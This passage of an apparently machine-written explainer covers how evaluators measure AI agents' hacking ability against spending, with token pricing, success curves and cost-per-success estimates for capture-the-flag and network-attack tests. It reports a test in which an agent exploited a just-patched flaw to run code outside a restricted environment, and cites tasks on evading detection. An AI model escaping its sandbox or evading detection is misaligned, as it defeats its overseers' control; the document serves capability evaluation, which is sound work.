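| Hosted workspace | 1 hour | $0.08 | $0.08 | $0.09 |
| **Total** | | **$3.59** | **$45.08** | **$4.67** |

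Without caching, the run costs more than twelve times as much. A $5 budget would cover the run with caching but cut it off early without, even though the model and scaffold are the same. The effect depends on the length of the conversation. In Anthropic's example, a coding session with 50,000 input tokens, caching reduces the bill only from 58 cents to 43. The total in the table assumes that the agent never pauses for more than five minutes. One longer pause halfway through would add about 53 cents.

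Anthropic and OpenAI charge the same for ordinary input and output on these two models, but OpenAI charges twice as much for rereading, which makes this run cost 30% more at OpenAI's prices. The comparison isolates the effect of price and can't predict what GPT-6.2 Astra would actually cost, because a different model would take a different number of steps. In the hacking challenges that Kassianik and colleagues used, for example, GPT-5.5 averaged 21 tool calls and DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 145.

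Recomputing is more reliable for an open-weight model, provided the hosts run the same version of it. On DeepSeek's own service, the tokens in this run would cost 8 cents on V4 Flash, or 16 cents at peak hours. At DeepSeek's earlier prices, they would have cost 4 cents. The host with the lowest advertised price may not be the cheapest for an agent. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* lists input and output at less than half of DeepSeek's lowest prices, but the run would cost 12 cents there because Doubleword charges nearly three times as much for rereading.

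### How fast a given ability gets cheaper

Estimates of the fall in AI prices range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, mostly because they measure different things. Cottier and colleagues (2025), at the research institute Epoch AI, tracked the price per token of models that reached a fixed score. Matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 by December 2024. In their fitted trends, the price fell 40-fold a year for this milestone and between 9-fold and 900-fold a year across six benchmarks. The steepest falls came in the last year of their data, and they caution that these may not continue.

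Gundlach and colleagues found a slower decline in cost, between five- and tenfold a year. They measured the cost of running the whole benchmark instead of the price per token, so a model with cheap tokens doesn't look cheaper than it is if it uses many more of them. Their data also start later, in April 2024, and so miss the first and possibly fastest phase of the decline. They fitted the logarithm of the cost against the date and the score, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The cost fell 5.3-fold a year for science questions and 11.7-fold a year for competition mathematics.

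The estimated fall for SWE-bench Verified, the only one of the three benchmarks made up of agent tasks, is 4.7-fold. This estimate is based on 13 data points, and its 90% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the data are compatible with no fall. None of the three benchmarks measures hacking, so applying the five-to-tenfold figure to break-ins means extrapolating from exam questions.

The prices of open-weight models give a clue to the causes, because competing hosts can't charge much above cost. Among these models, the cost of reaching a fixed score on the science questions fell 4.6-fold a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.4, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute the remaining threefold fall to better algorithms in a broad sense. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that developers can spend more on training to make a model cheaper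 to use, which helps explain the larger estimates. They may train a small model on the output of a large one (distillation), or train it on far more text than would otherwise be efficient. By one estimate, ten to a hundred times as much training reduces inference by about nine-tenths. An attacker who downloads such a model benefits from training that somebody else paid for.

List prices that aren't adjusted for model ability fall more slowly. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) calculated that they halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models.

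More recent figures describe what customers pay on average. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reported in October that an index from the data company Silicon Data had dropped below $1 per million tokens, 54% under its late-May peak. A second index, based on what businesses spend with OpenAI and Anthropic, had fallen 48% since late February. These declines partly reflect price cuts, but customers have also moved to cheaper models, and long agent sessions contain a lot of cached text, which is billed at a discount. Neither index therefore shows how much cheaper a fixed level of ability has become. Silicon Data has warned people not to read its index as a price tag, according to the Los Angeles Times' *With token prices collapsing and regulation rising, AI’s pricing power looks fragile* (2026).

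If prices fall five- to tenfold a year, a run that costs $1,000 today would cost $100 in 12 to 17 months. An evaluator who wants a test to remain informative for a year about attackers with $100 should run it at $500 to $1,000. The cheaper version will probably use a different model, though. Gundlach and colleagues found only one closed model whose price changed after release, and DeepSeek V4 Flash became more expensive. If the same model's price is cut, the evaluator can multiply the old token count by the new price, but finding out whether a cheaper model has learned the same skill requires a new test.

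### Why the best models have not become cheap

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model rose between 3- and 18-fold a year. Record-setting models have tended to be larger and to reason for longer. If the price of inference falls to a tenth but the next small improvement needs a hundred times as much inference, running the record-holding model costs ten times as much as before. In an extreme case, OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 per task at its most expensive setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. When Gundlach and colleagues held spending constant, progress on the science questions was about half as fast, but the difference was much smaller on mathematics and software.

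List prices for flagship models have not followed the general fall either. OpenAI's *API Pricing* once listed GPT-5.5, then the company's flagship, at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 and $50, and GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 and $40. The latest cut was larger for agents because OpenAI also reduced the price of rereading from $1.00 to $0.40 per million tokens. The tokens in the 100-step run would cost $8.15 on GPT-6 Astra and $4.38 on GPT-6.2 Astra, a fall of 46%, compared with 20% for the input and output prices.

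Agents also use five to thirty times as many tokens per task as chatbots, according to a forecast by the consultancy Gartner reported in IT-Online's *90% drop in cost of 1trn-parameter LLM inference by 2030* (2026). Gartner expects total spending on inference to rise even as each token gets cheaper. The newest abilities will probably remain expensive for attackers, while more people will be able to afford last year's.

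### What to write down

Anyone who returns to a test after two years should be able to multiply its counts by current prices. This is hard when the records are incomplete. Gundlach and colleagues had to recover old prices from archived web pages, some of which would not load. They had no history of cache prices, so they used current ones, although caching makes up a significant part of the cost on SWE-bench Verified. They left out published results that didn't identify the model version.

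A usable report gives the exact version of the model, the host, the date and hour of the runs, and the speed of service. It includes the number of new, stored, reread and output tokens, and how long the host kept the stored text. It lists every paid tool with its price and number of calls. For a model on the evaluator's own hardware, it gives the type of processor, the hours used and how busy the machines were. One-off development and anything the evaluator left out each have their own line, as in the account that Kassianik and colleagues published.

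Totals for a whole run are not quite enough, because some prices depend on the length of each prompt. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens, and the last four steps of the 100-step run would exceed that length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a similar rule that doubles the input price above 272,000 tokens. Logging a count for each step solves the problem, and the scaffold can usually do this automatically.

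The spending limit and the money spent on failed attempts belong in the report even when the agent never succeeded. Irregular points out that a hard task still unsolved after $10,000 of tokens is very different from one the evaluator abandoned after $2. The report should also include any money spent on helping the model, whether with better tools or with people.

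## Running the tests and drawing success against spending

A scaffold that logs spending at every step records how much an agent had spent when it first solved each task, along with the total. An evaluator can use the spending at first success to draw a success curve, which plots the share of tasks solved against the amount spent. One set of long runs can then approximate the results of tests at many smaller budgets.

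### From a set of runs to a curve

The evaluator first fixes the configuration, including the model version and the prompts, and keeps it unchanged until the last run has finished. The evaluator then sets a spending cap well above what most successes are likely to need. The agent makes several attempts at each task, each from a fresh start with no memory of the others. A verifier scores every answer the agent submits, and the scaffold records the total spent so far. A run ends when the agent succeeds, reaches the cap or stops making progress, and the evaluator should log which of these happened. A technical fault doesn't count as a failure. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, repeated any run in which a single model call took longer than 90 minutes.

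They define the curve as follows. For run i, s_i is 1 if any submission was correct and 0 otherwise, and κ_i is the amount spent when the first correct submission arrived. With N runs,

S(t) = (1/N) × Σ s_i · 1(κ_i ≤ t),

where 1(κ_i ≤ t) equals 1 if the run had succeeded by the time it had spent t, and 0 if it had not. S(t) is therefore the share of runs that succeeded within a budget of t. On tasks with partial credit, s_i is the best score in the run. Here are five invented runs at one task, with a cap of 10 million tokens.

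| Run | How it ended | Tokens at first success | Within 2 million | Within 5 million | Within 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 1.2 million | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Success | 3 million | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Success | 7 million | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | Gave up at 4 million | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Hit the cap | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **S(t)** | | | **20%** | **40%** | **60%** |

Runs 4 and 5 both count as zero, but a higher limit would not have changed the result of run 4, while run 5 might have succeeded at 11 million tokens. The horizontal axis shows the limit, not the average amount used. With a limit of 5 million, the five runs would use 18.2 million tokens in total instead of 25 million, because some stop early.

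For a whole benchmark, the evaluator averages over all runs of all tasks. To draw the curve in dollars, the evaluator replaces each token count with the price of everything the run had used by that point. Five runs per task are enough for a benchmark average but too few to judge an agent on one dangerous task, because an agent that succeeds one time in five will fail all five runs about a third of the time.

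Most published curves have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each step to the right multiplies the spending. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that such charts make the returns on spending look better than they are. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) reports that the success rate in hacking tests rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. If a doubling adds three percentage points, the next three points after 50 million tokens take another 50 million tokens, and the three after that take 100 million more.

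### Seven benchmarks at large budgets

The broadest set of curves comes from McFadyen and colleagues. Their main experiment tested three Claude Opus models and three GPT-5 models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks outside computer security. All used the same simple scaffold. Each model attempted every task ten times, five with feedback from the scaffold on whether its answers were correct and five without, for almost 24,000 runs in total. The researchers added AISI's existing results on two hacking benchmarks, which cover ten and five models and bring the total number of models to twelve. The newest is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

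They compared their caps with the budgets other evaluators normally use, but those budgets were hard to find. Of 61 sources they checked, 42 gave no token limit and 57 gave no cost limit. Where a benchmark had only a time or step limit, they estimated the equivalent in tokens from their own runs.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget, in tokens | Cap, in tokens | Average gain beyond the usual budget | Gain per tenfold increase |
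|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 100 | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 |
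| Capture-the-flag tasks (hacking) | 71 | No estimate | 50 million | No estimate | No estimate |
| The Last Ones (simulated attack on a company network) | 1 | No estimate | 100 million | No estimate | No estimate |

The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the top of the usual range and the cap. TerminalBench's total gain looks nearly as flat as SWE-Bench Pro's, but its cap is only 1.4 times the usual maximum, so its gain per tenfold increase is noticeably larger. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these two software benchmarks by about 25%. Software agents therefore do benefit from larger budgets, and a test at the top of the usual range, unlike one at the bottom, already captures most of the benefit.

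The FrontierMath figure is uncertain. The gain of 11.7 points amounts to about one and a half of the twelve tasks, and the newer models may have seen some of the problems in training. HealthBench is the only benchmark on which every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. McFadyen and colleagues add that their scaffold, or the language model that graded the answers, may be partly responsible.

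The researchers separated three possible reasons for the newer models' higher scores at large budgets: reach, efficiency and reliability. A model's reach is the share of tasks it solves in at least two runs, which excludes most lucky successes. Its efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs on the tasks within its reach, and its reliability is the share of runs in which it solves those tasks. The analysis left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. Reach improved on all six benchmarks included, reliability on five, and efficiency on four.

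Newer models improved in all three ways on the hacking tasks. In the fitted trend, for a task of average difficulty, the newest model was 49 percentage points more likely than the oldest to be able to solve it. It was also 22 points more reliable and needed about a quarter of the output tokens. The token comparison is slightly uneven because the two models can solve different sets of tasks. On the 27 tasks that every model could solve, the newest needed about 40% as many tokens as the oldest.

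McFadyen and colleagues conclude that reach and reliability account for most of the progress. Better reach often appears only at the high-spending end of the curve, so a test with a small budget won't detect it. Better efficiency shifts the whole curve to the left, which matters most to someone with $100 to spend. The fitted trend in efficiency was steepest for hacking.

### One long run or several short ones

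A budget of 10 million tokens can be used for one long attempt (serial spending) or several shorter ones (parallel spending). In the table of five runs, one attempt of 10 million tokens succeeds 60% of the time. Two of the five runs had succeeded by 5 million tokens, so the pass@k formula gives two attempts of that length a success rate of 1 − C(3,2)/C(5,2), or 70%. With only 2 million tokens in total, the single attempt does better. It succeeds 20% of the time, while two attempts of 1 million tokens each have a success rate of 0% because no run had succeeded by then.

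McFadyen and colleagues found the same pattern when they recalculated their results for ten short attempts instead of one long one. At the caps, splitting the budget added 28 points on HealthBench and 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, but only 6 on TerminalBench and 3 on each of the other two. Splitting began to beat a single long attempt at a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only somewhere above 23 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models gained less from splitting, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath. As always with pass@k, the figures hold only if something picks out the successful attempt, which is an optimistic assumption for medical advice.

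On short tasks, the better strategy can change within a few thousand tokens. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 fifteen hard programming problems. With 1,000 tokens, independent attempts solved 80% of them, and an agent that revised its program in response to feedback solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, independent attempts solved 78% and the revising agent solved 93%.

Very long runs eventually lose this advantage. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) let four commercial agents work for up to 100 million tokens on problems where a solution can always get a little better, such as packing shapes into a small space. They compared the agents' progress with what fresh attempts would achieve. If one set has ten times as many independent attempts as another, the odds are ten to one that the larger set contains the best attempt. Those odds equal a 400-point lead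 on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. An agent that gains less than 400 points from ten times as many tokens is therefore improving more slowly than fresh attempts would.

Across fourteen problems, all four agents dropped below that rate by the largest budgets. On one packing puzzle, an agent running the model Kimi K2.7 crossed below it at 38 million tokens, which suggests dividing 100 million tokens into two or three sessions. The best result from three sessions beat one long session by 264 points and ten short sessions by 355, equivalent to winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons. A test on a machine-learning benchmark also favoured an intermediate number of sessions. The crossing point for the puzzle differed from the one for its benchmark as a whole, so an evaluator can't simply look it up.

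### Memory, second tries and feedback

A long run produces more text than a model can read at once. The scaffold that McFadyen and colleagues used handled this by compaction, replacing the earlier steps with a summary written by the model whenever the conversation passed 130,000 tokens. Without compaction, an agent couldn't use most of a 10-million-token budget. But summaries lose detail. After the first few compactions, the agents that Liu, Mang and colleagues tested improved no faster than fresh attempts would have. Compaction may not be the only cause, since the researchers also suspect that agents commit early to one approach and then struggle to abandon it.

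Allowing further submissions improved results on every benchmark in the McFadyen experiment. Between the first submission and the best result, success rose by 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Three or four submissions were enough to get 90% of the benefit on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, but Humanity's Last Exam took twelve or thirteen. On that exam, further submissions added 25 points if the agent learned whether each one was correct and 9 if it didn't. On TerminalBench, this feedback cut the number of submissions needed for 90% of the benefit from fourteen to five.

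Unlimited submissions also give a faulty verifier more chances to accept a wrong answer. McFadyen and colleagues checked for this on the exam, which a language model marked. Two stronger models reviewed a sample and found one wrongly accepted answer among 2,186 incorrect ones. At that rate, ten tries could inflate a score by at most half a point, and a hundred by nearly five. Any benchmark with a weaker verifier needs a limit on submissions.

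### An agent that knows its limit

Agents sometimes stop with most of their budget unspent. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was given difficult research questions and up to 100 calls to each of two web tools. It made 14 searches on average and answered 12.6% of the questions correctly. The scaffold was then changed to give initial advice on how to spend the budget and to display what remained after every step. With these changes, the agent scored 12.8% on a budget of only ten calls to each tool and 14.6% on a budget of 100. It also kept improving at larger budgets where the agent with the original scaffold had levelled off.

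Mentioning the limit once in the prompt may achieve much less. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) report in *Budget Internalization* that models not trained on such instructions largely ignore them. Agents also judge poorly how much they will need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed five leading models replays of past runs and asked at each step how much more the task would take. The models usually guessed too low. In runs that ended in failure, they still rated success as feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the spending had occurred.

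To plot the curve's value at 1 million tokens, evaluators take a 10-million-token run and ignore everything after the first million. This is exact only if the agent would have behaved the same way under the lower limit. In a note on measures of agent ability, METR says more generally that shortening a long run and setting a lower limit give the same result if each run depends only on the past, not on expectations about the future. An agent told it has 1 million tokens may go straight for the most likely weakness, while one told it has 10 million starts with a thorough survey. The shortened run would then understate what the agent can do with 1 million tokens.

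The scaffold can add to the difference. When Zavidnyi and colleagues limited the small model Qwen3.5-4B to 4,000 tokens for each graduate-level science question, 96% of its responses hit the limit before reaching an answer. Interrupting the reasoning and demanding an answer raised accuracy by 56 points. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) sets an agentic task that requires planning ahead. The agent has 5 million tokens to find a way of labelling millions of items that uses few tokens. It can check its remaining budget at any time and must save its answers before the budget runs out. An agent given 50 million tokens might reasonably still be experimenting after 5 million, so an evaluator who cut off its run there would find no answers.

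METR considers the size of the effect unclear and recommends telling agents both the budget and the scoring rule. An evaluator can check for the effect by repeating a sample of tasks with a real spending limit at one or two points on the curve. If the results differ, those from the real limit better indicate what someone with little money could do.

### When the curve goes flat

A flat curve suggests that the agent has reached the limit of its ability. McFadyen and colleagues use a simple test, the slope over the second half of the budget:

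g = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2.

They treat a curve as flat if g is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. With five runs on each of 100 tasks, one success in the second half of the budget gives a slope of 0.7 and two give 1.3, so a single extra success can decide whether the curve counts as flat. On the twelve FrontierMath tasks, one late success gives a slope of 5.5, so a flat curve there means only that no run succeeded late.

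By this test, all ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens, as were all six on TerminalBench at 10 million. On The Last Ones, the oldest and the newest of five models had levelled off, probably for opposite reasons. The attack seems to have been too hard for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of it.

An evaluator should check how the unsuccessful runs ended before blaming the model for a flat curve. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when the agent submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, 98% of runs ended this way and 2% used the full budget. The curve is flat at 5 million tokens partly because hardly any agents were still working by then. Runs can also end early because of a limit on steps or time, or because the agent has no information that budget remains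 and quits. Liu, Mang and colleagues handled early exits by resuming the session.

Training can also produce a plateau. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained small reasoning models with a limit on response length, a common way to save money. After training with a 4,000-token limit, Qwen3.5-4B scored 35 points higher than the original on competition mathematics when both were limited to 4,000 tokens. With 64,000 tokens, it scored 30 points lower, because it had learned to be brief while the original kept improving. Making it continue hardly helped. That version of the model does plateau, but anyone who can download the original can avoid the problem, so it's worth testing more than one version of an open-weight model.

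Testers can address these causes by raising the cap, showing the agent its remaining budget, starting some fresh runs, and trying a second scaffold. If the curve is still flat after that, and solvable tasks remained, the most likely explanation is a limit in the agent's ability.

### Reporting a curve that is still rising

If the curve is still rising at the cap, the final score is a lower bound, as AISI stresses. The report should label it as one and give the curve's slope at the cap and the share of runs left unfinished. In the invented example, the result is "at least 60% at 10 million tokens, with one run in five unfinished". Run 4 had already given up, so a higher cap with the same scaffold could raise the result for these runs to 80% at most.

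On TerminalBench with feedback, 66% of the runs in the McFadyen experiment succeeded, 21% ended in repetition and 13% ran out of tokens. More tokens alone could therefore have raised the success rate to about 79% at most. On SWE-Bench Pro, only 0.3% of runs ran out of tokens, so a higher cap would have helped very little unless the scaffold also gave the agents a way to stop repeating themselves.

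In computer security, raising the cap has been worth the money. Models solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, yet the average run under the higher cap cost AISI around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets", the point at which a larger budget no longer lets a model solve more tasks. That point can be well above the cutoff with the lowest cost per success, which the next section covers. Low caps also shorten measured time horizons because they cut off the longest tasks first.

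### Does the correctness signal flatter the agent?

Someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice can't tell it whether its last answer was right, so a test that gives an agent this feedback may not reflect what real users will see. However, the feedback had little effect on the gains from larger budgets on three benchmarks. Raising the budget beyond the usual level added 11.9 points on FrontierMath with feedback and 11.4 without it, and the two software benchmarks showed no real difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, the increase fell from 15.5 points to 8.3 without feedback, so feedback accounted for about half the gain there.

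The curves without feedback also give the agent some hidden help, because S(t) counts a run as a success if any submission was correct, even if the agent later replaced it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. SWE-Bench Pro was unaffected. The last submission is the fairest one to score for a user who has to act on one answer.

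An intruder can usually tell from the target computer whether an attempt has worked, and McFadyen and colleagues regard correctness feedback as most realistic where an outside check of this kind already exists. The test is still too generous, because a wrong submission only uses up tokens, whereas a real system may lock an account after a few wrong passwords. An evaluator interested in well-defended targets should limit the number of submissions to match. For dangerous laboratory work, where finding out whether a step has worked could take weeks, the curve without feedback is more realistic.

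## Estimating what one success costs

Cost per success is the cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number that succeeded. The success rate within a budget doesn't measure this, and it matters to anyone who can retry after a failure. In December 2025, Irregular proposed cost per success as a companion to the success rate in hacking tests. An attacker with a 1% success rate can still expect to get in for $100 if each run costs $1.

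### From a success rate to a price

Suppose each attempt costs a on average and succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before. The attacker pays a for the first attempt. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the attacker is back at the start with the same expected bill, E, still to pay. So

E = a + (1 − p)E, which gives E = a / p.

Irregular applied the measure to two of its own challenges, using a leading model's results. One involved a misused encryption scheme. The other required the agent to move from machine to machine through a network and exploit a publicly known flaw.

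| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Average cost of a successful run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused encryption | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Movement through a network | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

The network challenge's success rate is more than twice as high, but each success costs four times as much. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved when the cost per success is this manageable, no matter how low its success rate is.

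Almost all of the money goes on failures. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), which applies the same reasoning to the energy that agents use, separates the two parts:

E = cost of a successful run + (1 − p)/p × cost of a failed run.

The network challenge has 23 failures for every success, and those failures account for about $958 of the $965 cost of one success. Stopping hopeless runs sooner could save hundreds of dollars, while halving the cost of a successful run would save less than $4.

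Published comparisons use different cost figures. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model's cost per success is similar to GPT-5.5's or slightly higher. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports only that successful runs were substantially cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol's at equal token prices. The cost per success probably fell too, because GPT-6 Astra succeeded more often, but the comparison omits what each model spent on failures. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) deliberately excludes failures from its main cost figures and reports them separately. Its median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, compared with 81,510 for the median completed run. Excluding failures suits a reader who wants to know what a completed run used, but an attacker also has to pay for the failed runs.

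Cost per success is an average, so spending that much doesn't guarantee a success. An attacker with $224 can make 58 attempts at the encryption challenge, which gives a little under a two-thirds chance of at least one success. When p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is small, the chance of at least one success with a budget B is roughly 1 − e^(−B/E), where E is the cost per success. A 95% chance therefore takes about three times the cost per success, or $670 here.

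On a fixed budget, the configuration with the lower cost per success can be the worse choice. Suppose one agent costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, while another costs 50 cents and succeeds half the time. Their costs per success are $1.11 and $1.00, but someone with exactly $1 has a 90% chance of success with the first agent and only 75% with two attempts by the second. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) therefore compares methods by how fast the chance of total failure shrinks with each dollar, −ln(1 − p)/a, where p is the success rate and a is the cost per attempt. When p is small, this is almost equal to p/a, the inverse of cost per success, so the two rankings differ only when agents succeed fairly often.

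### Where to stop a run

Irregular cut runs off after 100 steps in the encryption challenge and after 1,000 in the network challenge, which explains part of the difference in cost. Any cost per success depends on the cutoff. For a cutoff c,

E(c) = M(c) / S(c),

where M(c) is the average spending per run when every run stops at success or at c, and S(c) is the height of the success curve at c.

Take 100 invented runs, of which 8 succeed after $2, 4 succeed after $10 and 88 never succeed, however long they continue.

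| Cutoff | Successes | Total spending | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0 | $100 | No finite figure |
| $2 | 8 | $200 | $25 |
| $10 | 12 | $936 | $78 |
| $20 | 12 | $1,816 | About $151 |

At the $10 cutoff, the eight early successes cost $16 in total and the other 92 runs cost $920. Raising the cutoff from $2 to $10 yields four more successes for $736, or $184 each. Raising it again to $20 costs another $880 and yields no more successes. An evaluator who reported only the $20 result would overstate the cost per success sixfold, because a sensible attacker would stop each run at $2 and start again.

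In a joint study published in March 2026, AISI and Irregular also found that cost per success on difficult subsets of their private hacking tasks fell as the budget grew and then rose again. Very small budgets produce few successes or none. Beyond some point, extra spending mostly prolongs runs in which the agent has already made a fatal error or met a problem it can't solve. AISI suggests calculating cost per success at several budget cutoffs to find where it is lowest. The logs of long runs already contain the data for this, though an agent that expects a short run may behave differently.

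The dip is a poor place to end a test of what the system can do, because 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only above 10 million tokens. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 steps averaged from under $1 on easy challenges to nearly $100 on a few hard ones, while AISI's longest runs cost about $10. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. The short runs would use at most 40 million tokens per success, and the long ones at least 117 million if every failure ran to the limit. But no number of short runs will solve a task that always takes more than 2 million tokens. It therefore makes sense to run the test at the high limit and then calculate the cost per success at each lower cutoff, one task at a time.

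Choosing the lowest point on the curve after the fact also makes the estimated cost per success too low. The 4.16% in the network challenge would result from one success in 24 runs. If so, a cutoff of $7.15 per run would have caught that success for about $172 instead of $965. But nobody could have known that cutoff beforehand, and in the next 24 runs the success might come at $30 or not at all. Using half of the runs to choose the cutoff and the other half to calculate the cost would give a fairer estimate.

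### One price for several tasks

Suppose an agent costs $1 per run, solves one task 2% of the time and never solves a second task. A hundred runs at each task should produce about two successes for $200, or $100 per success. But a success on the first task costs $50 on average, and no budget is large enough to produce one on the second. Adding eight more impossible tasks would raise the average to $500, but the solvable task would be no safer, because a success on it would still cost $50.

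Retries also change the average cost per success, because the easy tasks drop out first. In *The Retry Tax*, Huang (2026) imagines a set of tasks in which half have a 90% chance of success per attempt and half have 10%. One attempt at each task solves half of them, which works out to two attempts per success. Only a tenth of the unsolved tasks are easy. A second attempt at each unsolved task raises the share solved to 59% and the average to 2.54 attempts per success. If every task had a 50% chance, the average would stay at two. Huang proves that, if attempts are independent and cost the same, retries always raise the average cost per success when tasks differ in difficulty.

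In real records, retries raised the cost per success substantially. Huang reanalysed records of GPT-5 trying to fix each of 500 software faults four times, using a scaffold called OpenHands. With one attempt per fault, the agent solved 59.7% at about $0.70 per success. With up to four, it solved 70.0% at $1.32 per success, and each success added by the fourth attempt cost about $10.14. Going from one attempt to four typically raised the cost per success by 77% in twelve other coding configurations and by 24% in four customer-service ones.

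On the day Irregular published its proposal, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reported the measure for GPT-5.2-Codex, using Irregular's tests. The average cost per success was $5.90 for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, $32.80 for attacks on simulated networks and $17.90 for evading detection. The success rates on vulnerabilities and networks were almost identical, at 80% and 79%, even though each success on networks cost more than five times as much on average. The cost averages cover only solved challenges, so they exclude the model's failures, including its failure on every one of Irregular's longer, multi-stage scenarios.

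*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) accounts for unsolved tasks more explicitly. Its "cost of pass" is also the cost of an attempt divided by the chance of success, but it is calculated separately for each problem and is infinite when the model never succeeds. The paper then caps this cost at the price of a human expert, because a user would hire the expert if that were cheaper. For example, on problems from a 2024 school mathematics competition, the small model Llama-3.1-8B was right 12.5% of the time at about $0.0002 per attempt. Pooling the problems gives a cost per success of less than a fifth of a cent. Calculating each problem separately, with the expert included, gives an average of $15.33 per problem, which equals the cost of handing 23 of the 30 problems to an expert at $20 each, spread over all 30.

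In a security test, bug bounties, the rewards companies pay to people who report flaws, can serve as a rough price for human work. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* reports a test of agents on ten websites with flaws modelled on real incidents. The agents solved nine, six of them for under $1 per success and three for between $1 and $10. The bounties listed for seven of those nine range from $2,000 to $27,500. The real gap between these costs and the bounties is smaller, because the evaluators had already pointed the agents at a vulnerable site and told them what to retrieve. When the agents had to search the whole domain, cost per success rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5, and they no longer solved all nine. The figures also exclude the cost of building the agent, adapting it to a target and paying anyone to supervise it.

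A company that needs its agent to work every time can choose the wrong model if it compares cost per success. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran eighteen models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per success, at 12.7 cents. But Sol ranked third when each model's total test cost was divided by the number of tasks it solved in all 20 trials, and GPT-6 Astra rose from eighth to second.

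### When the target changes or fights back

An evaluator can restore a test target after each failure, but a real target may lock an account or alert its owner. In the earlier example, the attacker succeeds on 5% of attempts, the defenders detect the attacker after 20% of failures, and the chance of ever getting in is 21%. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) shows how to calculate the cost. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and ruins the chance for good with probability π (19% in the example), the chance of eventual success is p/(p + π) and the average number of attempts is 1/(p + π). If each attempt costs a, dividing the average cost by the chance of success gives a/p again.

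So an attacker with many similar targets pays the same per success as if no target ever reacted, but uses up more targets. At $10 per attempt, the attacker in the example spends about $42 per target and $200 per success. The $200 figure is nearly meaningless for an attacker who wants one particular target.

The effect is larger for attacks with several steps. If a break-in needs three such steps in order, and a ruined step ends the attempt, the chance of success falls to 0.9% and the cost per success rises to nearly $5,800. If the agent could freely retry every step, the cost per success would be $600. A test that allows such retries on a target that never reacts could therefore understate the real cost almost tenfold.

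Some targets change for reasons unrelated to the attack. In one of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, Irregular asked the agent to run code outside a restricted environment. The agent noticed that the software's developers had merged a relevant fix into the public source code 55 minutes before the test began. Within about five hours of the merge, it exploited the flaw in the installed version, which still lacked the fix. The developers released the corrected version four days later. An attacker using the same route would have had to make every attempt before users installed that release. Running attempts in parallel would fit more of them into that period, but a success rate measured before the release can't be used to estimate the cost of a success after it.

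Dependence between attempts can also lower the cost of a success. If the scaffold saves what an agent learned from a failed attempt, the next attempt may be more likely to succeed, and a/p then overstates the cost. The evaluator has to run the whole sequence of attempts to measure the actual cost.

### When successes are few or absent

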